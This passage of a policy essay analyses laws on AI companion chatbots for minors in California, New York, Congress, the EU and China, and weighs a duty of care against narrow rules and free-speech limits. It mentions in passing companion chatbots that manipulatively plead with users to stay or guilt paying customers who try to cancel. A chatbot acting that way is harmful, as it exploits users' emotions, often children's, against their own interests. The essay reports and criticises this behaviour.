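These rules address many of the problems researchers have found in AI companions. The crisis rule takes into account that some children are afraid of a parent, and the ban on discouraging breaks covers manipulative replies when a user says goodbye. The two-hour limit has less evidence behind it, but parents can change it, so the wrong limit would do little harm.

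Companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue don't need the audit until 2032. Character.AI's service would almost certainly be exempt until then, given how little its buyer bid, and Luka probably would be too. The rule will mostly apply to makers of general assistants, while the best-known companion services go unaudited for five years. The full reports stay confidential, and the public gets only a summary.

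SB 1119 removes SB 243's rules for known minors, such as the reminder every three hours, but most of their replacements don't start until July 2027. If the removal takes effect in January 2027, as the text implies, children in California will have fewer protections for six months.

The law also makes it cheaper to ban children than to build them a safer companion, so some companies will probably choose the ban.

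### New York's twelve unsafe features

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's second law on 28 October 2026. It defines twelve "unsafe" features and forbids companies to provide them to minors. Its definition of a companion covers any generative AI that holds an ongoing conversation, including assistants such as ChatGPT. It exempts chatbots for customer service, research and technical help, but in most cases only if they can't talk about anything else.

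*New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human* (Yanes, 2026) reports that companies must verify users' ages from 1 January, but the law's text requires this only if a company wants to offer the unsafe features to adults. A company could avoid age checks by giving everyone the restricted version. A company that checks ages must offer more than one method, including at least one that doesn't need a government document or that keeps the user anonymous. It must then delete the data it collected.

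Several of the twelve features are clearly dangerous, such as promoting self-harm or encouraging a child to keep secrets, but others are close to normal conversation. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a data protection and AI governance nonprofit, asked where "ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins" (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*).

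Suppose that Isla, who is 14, lives in New York and writes to a chatbot on a Thursday, "Can you look at my history essay? I've had an awful week." It could reply:

- "I hate it when you're sad. I'll always be here, even when your friends aren't."
- "I think your second paragraph is brilliant."
- "You told me on Monday that you weren't sleeping. Is that any better?"

An AI companion's promise to always be there is illegal because the law prohibits claiming human emotions, implying a personal relationship and making emotional appeals, and the promise does all three.

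The praise for the paragraph is harder to judge. The law bars replies framed as the chatbot's "personal opinions", and "I think" may be enough to break that rule. It also bars flattery, which it doesn't define. A company could have the chatbot write, "The second paragraph is the strongest, because it explains why the strike failed." Isla would get the same feedback, and the chatbot would no longer seem to have a view of its own, but an official could still call this flattery. California's rule is clearer because it covers only praise that is excessive and out of proportion to the context.

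The question about sleep is the most caring of the three, but it is probably illegal. The law forbids a chatbot to use information about a minor's health or personal life that the minor gave more than twelve hours earlier or in a previous session. It has no exception for safety, so if Isla had written on Monday that she wanted to die, the law could stop the company from taking that into account on Thursday. California's restriction on memory exempts information needed to keep a child safe.

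A chatbot is unlikely to break New York's law if it talks with a minor only about the matter at hand, in an impersonal voice, and uses only what the child has just told it. Much ordinary conversation goes beyond these limits. The state's attorney general can issue rules to clarify the law, but its wording on memory is already clear, so an exception for safety may require an amendment.

Hochul's description of the memory rule differs from its text. LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that Hochul said chatbots would no longer be allowed to "keep" sensitive information about a minor's health. The rule forbids chatbots to use old information but does not require companies to delete it.

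The law also bars a chatbot from suggesting that it is a fictional character who is human or alive. A 17-year-old in New York therefore can't play out a story with a pirate persona, even though nobody would be deceived. An unfeeling robot persona might be legal.

New York is stricter about mistakes too. California requires reasonable measures to prevent barred replies, but New York's definition covers a feature that produces one "at any point" in a conversation. No company can guarantee that this will never happen. If one reply in 10,000 is barred, a chatbot that sends a million replies to minors in New York will break the rule about 100 times.

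The cost depends on what counts as a violation, which the law doesn't define. Suppose that 1,000 minors each receive 20 barred replies. The maximum penalty would be:

one violation for the feature: $25,000

one for each child: 1,000 × $25,000 = $25 million

one for each reply: 20,000 × $25,000 = $500 million

A court would be unlikely to impose the largest sum for an honest mistake, but a cautious company may still shut minors out to avoid that risk. Before the bill became law, the Business Council of New York State called its definition of a chatbot too broad and argued that the bill would in effect cut minors off from useful technology, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*. The council represents businesses, but the bill's text supports part of its complaint.

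### Bills in Congress

No federal law specifically requires chatbot companies to test for harm to children or guard against it (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *It's Time for Accountability*, 30 November 2026). Several bills would change that.

The GUARD Act, which senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025, would ban AI companions for minors and require age checks. Chatbots would have to tell all users that they are not human and have no professional credentials. According to *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), a press release from Hawley's office, companies would face criminal penalties if their chatbots engaged in sexually explicit conduct with minors or solicited them to harm themselves. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on 30 April 2026. In May, the law firm Covington described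 it as awaiting a full Senate vote, and none appears to have taken place since. Civil liberties and privacy groups object that the bill's language is too broad, according to The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI*.

The CHATBOT Act, from senators Ted Cruz and Brian Schatz, would instead rely on parents, who could set time limits, adjust privacy settings and turn off rewards and notifications. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, also opposes this bill in *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family* (Mullin, 2026).

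The House of Representatives passed a package of online child-safety measures in late June 2026, but PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026) warned that the Senate had different versions of some of them. In August a Senate committee approved four bills of its own covering addictive design and chatbots, including the Kids Online Safety Act. Several senators had called the House package "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. Hagen (2026), in *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*, reports that the two chambers still had to settle their differences.

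State legislators introduced nearly 100 chatbot bills in 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026). LaCasse reports that 12 states had passed some form of chatbot safety law by July. President Trump has warned states not to regulate AI, so some of these laws may face federal opposition.

### Europe and China

Since August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required companies to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably observant person. The maker of an app sold as an "AI companion" can argue that this is obvious. Another part of the Act, in force since February 2025, bans AI that uses manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause significant harm. The ban covers techniques that have this effect as well as those meant to have it, so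 a regulator wouldn't need to prove that a company intended its companion to plead with users to stay. But the regulator would have to show significant harm, which is difficult if the pleading delays a user by only a minute each time.

China has gone further in regulating the relationship itself. In December 2025 its internet regulator published draft rules for AI services that imitate human personality and engage users emotionally. Under the draft, companies would have to remind users to take a break after two hours, let them leave easily, and have a human take over a conversation if a user threatened suicide. The human takeover is more than New York or California requires. Children would need a guardian's consent to use such services for emotional companionship. A final version of the rules appears to have taken effect in July 2026.

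### A duty of care or narrower rules

A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants Congress to impose one on chatbot companies to protect minors. Companies would also have to test their products for risks to minors and publish the results. The group argues that voluntary promises are too weak, because a company can drop them when they get in the way of growth. It cites a finding that large AI companies had kept only half of the general safety commitments they made to the White House in 2023.

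American courts sometimes explain reasonable care with a formula that Judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947. A company should take a precaution if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent and L is the size of that harm. Suppose that a companion service with a million users could hire 24 people to review suicide alerts at $70,000 each, or $1.68 million a year. If the loss of a life counts as $10 million, the reviewers are worth their cost if they prevent one death about every six years:

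1.68 / 10 ≈ 0.17 deaths a year

Courts don't usually do this arithmetic, and nobody knows how many deaths reviewers would prevent. But the example shows how a duty of care can require a precaution that isn't in any statute.

Ambrose argues for narrower rules and thinks many bills rely on vague definitions of harm and copy measures that didn't work for social media. Ambrose recommends that lawmakers define their terms clearly, set standards for AI that offers professional services such as therapy, and deal directly with children's conversations about suicide. Ambrose advises against time limits and against unfairly blaming sycophancy. With so many state bills, companies could also face differing rules that are expensive to follow and protect children poorly.

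New York's law supports Ambrose's argument, since a company can't tell from the law's text whether its chatbot may praise an essay. But a narrow rule covers only the dangers lawmakers anticipated. SB 243 addressed suicide and sexual content but not companions that plead with users to stay, a behavior researchers were documenting that same year. Companies can also lobby for narrow definitions that leave out their products. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) reports that technology companies have tried to shape state rules so that some of their main products are exempt.

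The usual objection to a duty of care is that a company can't know in advance what a court will find reasonable, so it may remove anything risky, including the comfort that some users value. Carmakers and hospitals keep operating under the same uncertainty, but they have decades of court decisions and professional standards to guide them. Companion makers have almost none, and the settlement in Garcia's case removed one chance to create some.

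An earlier version of California's SB 1119 would have required companies to ensure that their companions posed no unreasonable risk of harm to minors, and would have let families seek punitive damages. The final law contains neither provision, but it still requires a company to reasonably reduce the risks its own assessment finds. A company that assesses risks less carefully will therefore find fewer that it has to reduce.

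Exact rules and a general duty of care work best together. A few rules can cover dangers that researchers have already documented, such as romantic replies to children, while the duty covers dangers nobody has foreseen. The law could treat published testing as evidence of reasonable care, which would give companies some of the certainty they want. Courts could still punish a company that met every rule but ignored an obvious danger.

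### The free-speech objection

A law that restricts what a chatbot may write could violate the First Amendment even if software has no rights, because the company may be expressing itself through the chatbot and users have a right to receive information. Minors have speech rights too, and in 2011 the Supreme Court struck down a California law that banned selling them violent video games. New York's ban on "personal opinions" looks especially vulnerable because it restricts speech based on its content.

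Age checks may also deter adults from discussing an abortion or a religious doubt with a chatbot if they must show a passport first. In 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires age checks on pornographic websites. That decision helps states that want to keep sexual role-play from children, but it gives weaker support to age checks before ordinary conversation.

Supporters of regulation can reply that many of the rules don't restrict ideas. A limit on notifications or a duty to test a product governs what the company does, whatever the companion talks about. The government may also ban misleading commercial claims and require businesses to disclose plain facts. When a paid companion tells a customer who is about to cancel that it will be lonely, its words are close to a false sales pitch. Supporters can also point out that Conway was not willing to treat a companion's output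 as speech, but this is a weak defence because her ruling was provisional and another court may disagree.

This reply applies to crisis protocols, honest answers to the question "Are you human?" and bans on emotional pressure to buy something, but not to a rule against telling a 17-year-old which of two poems is better. If New York's legislature wants its law to survive a challenge, it should limit the ban on opinions to those that imply human feelings, and allow fiction that both sides plainly understand as fiction. Until then, the law's severability clause offers some protection, because a court can strike down one of the twelve features and leave the others in force.
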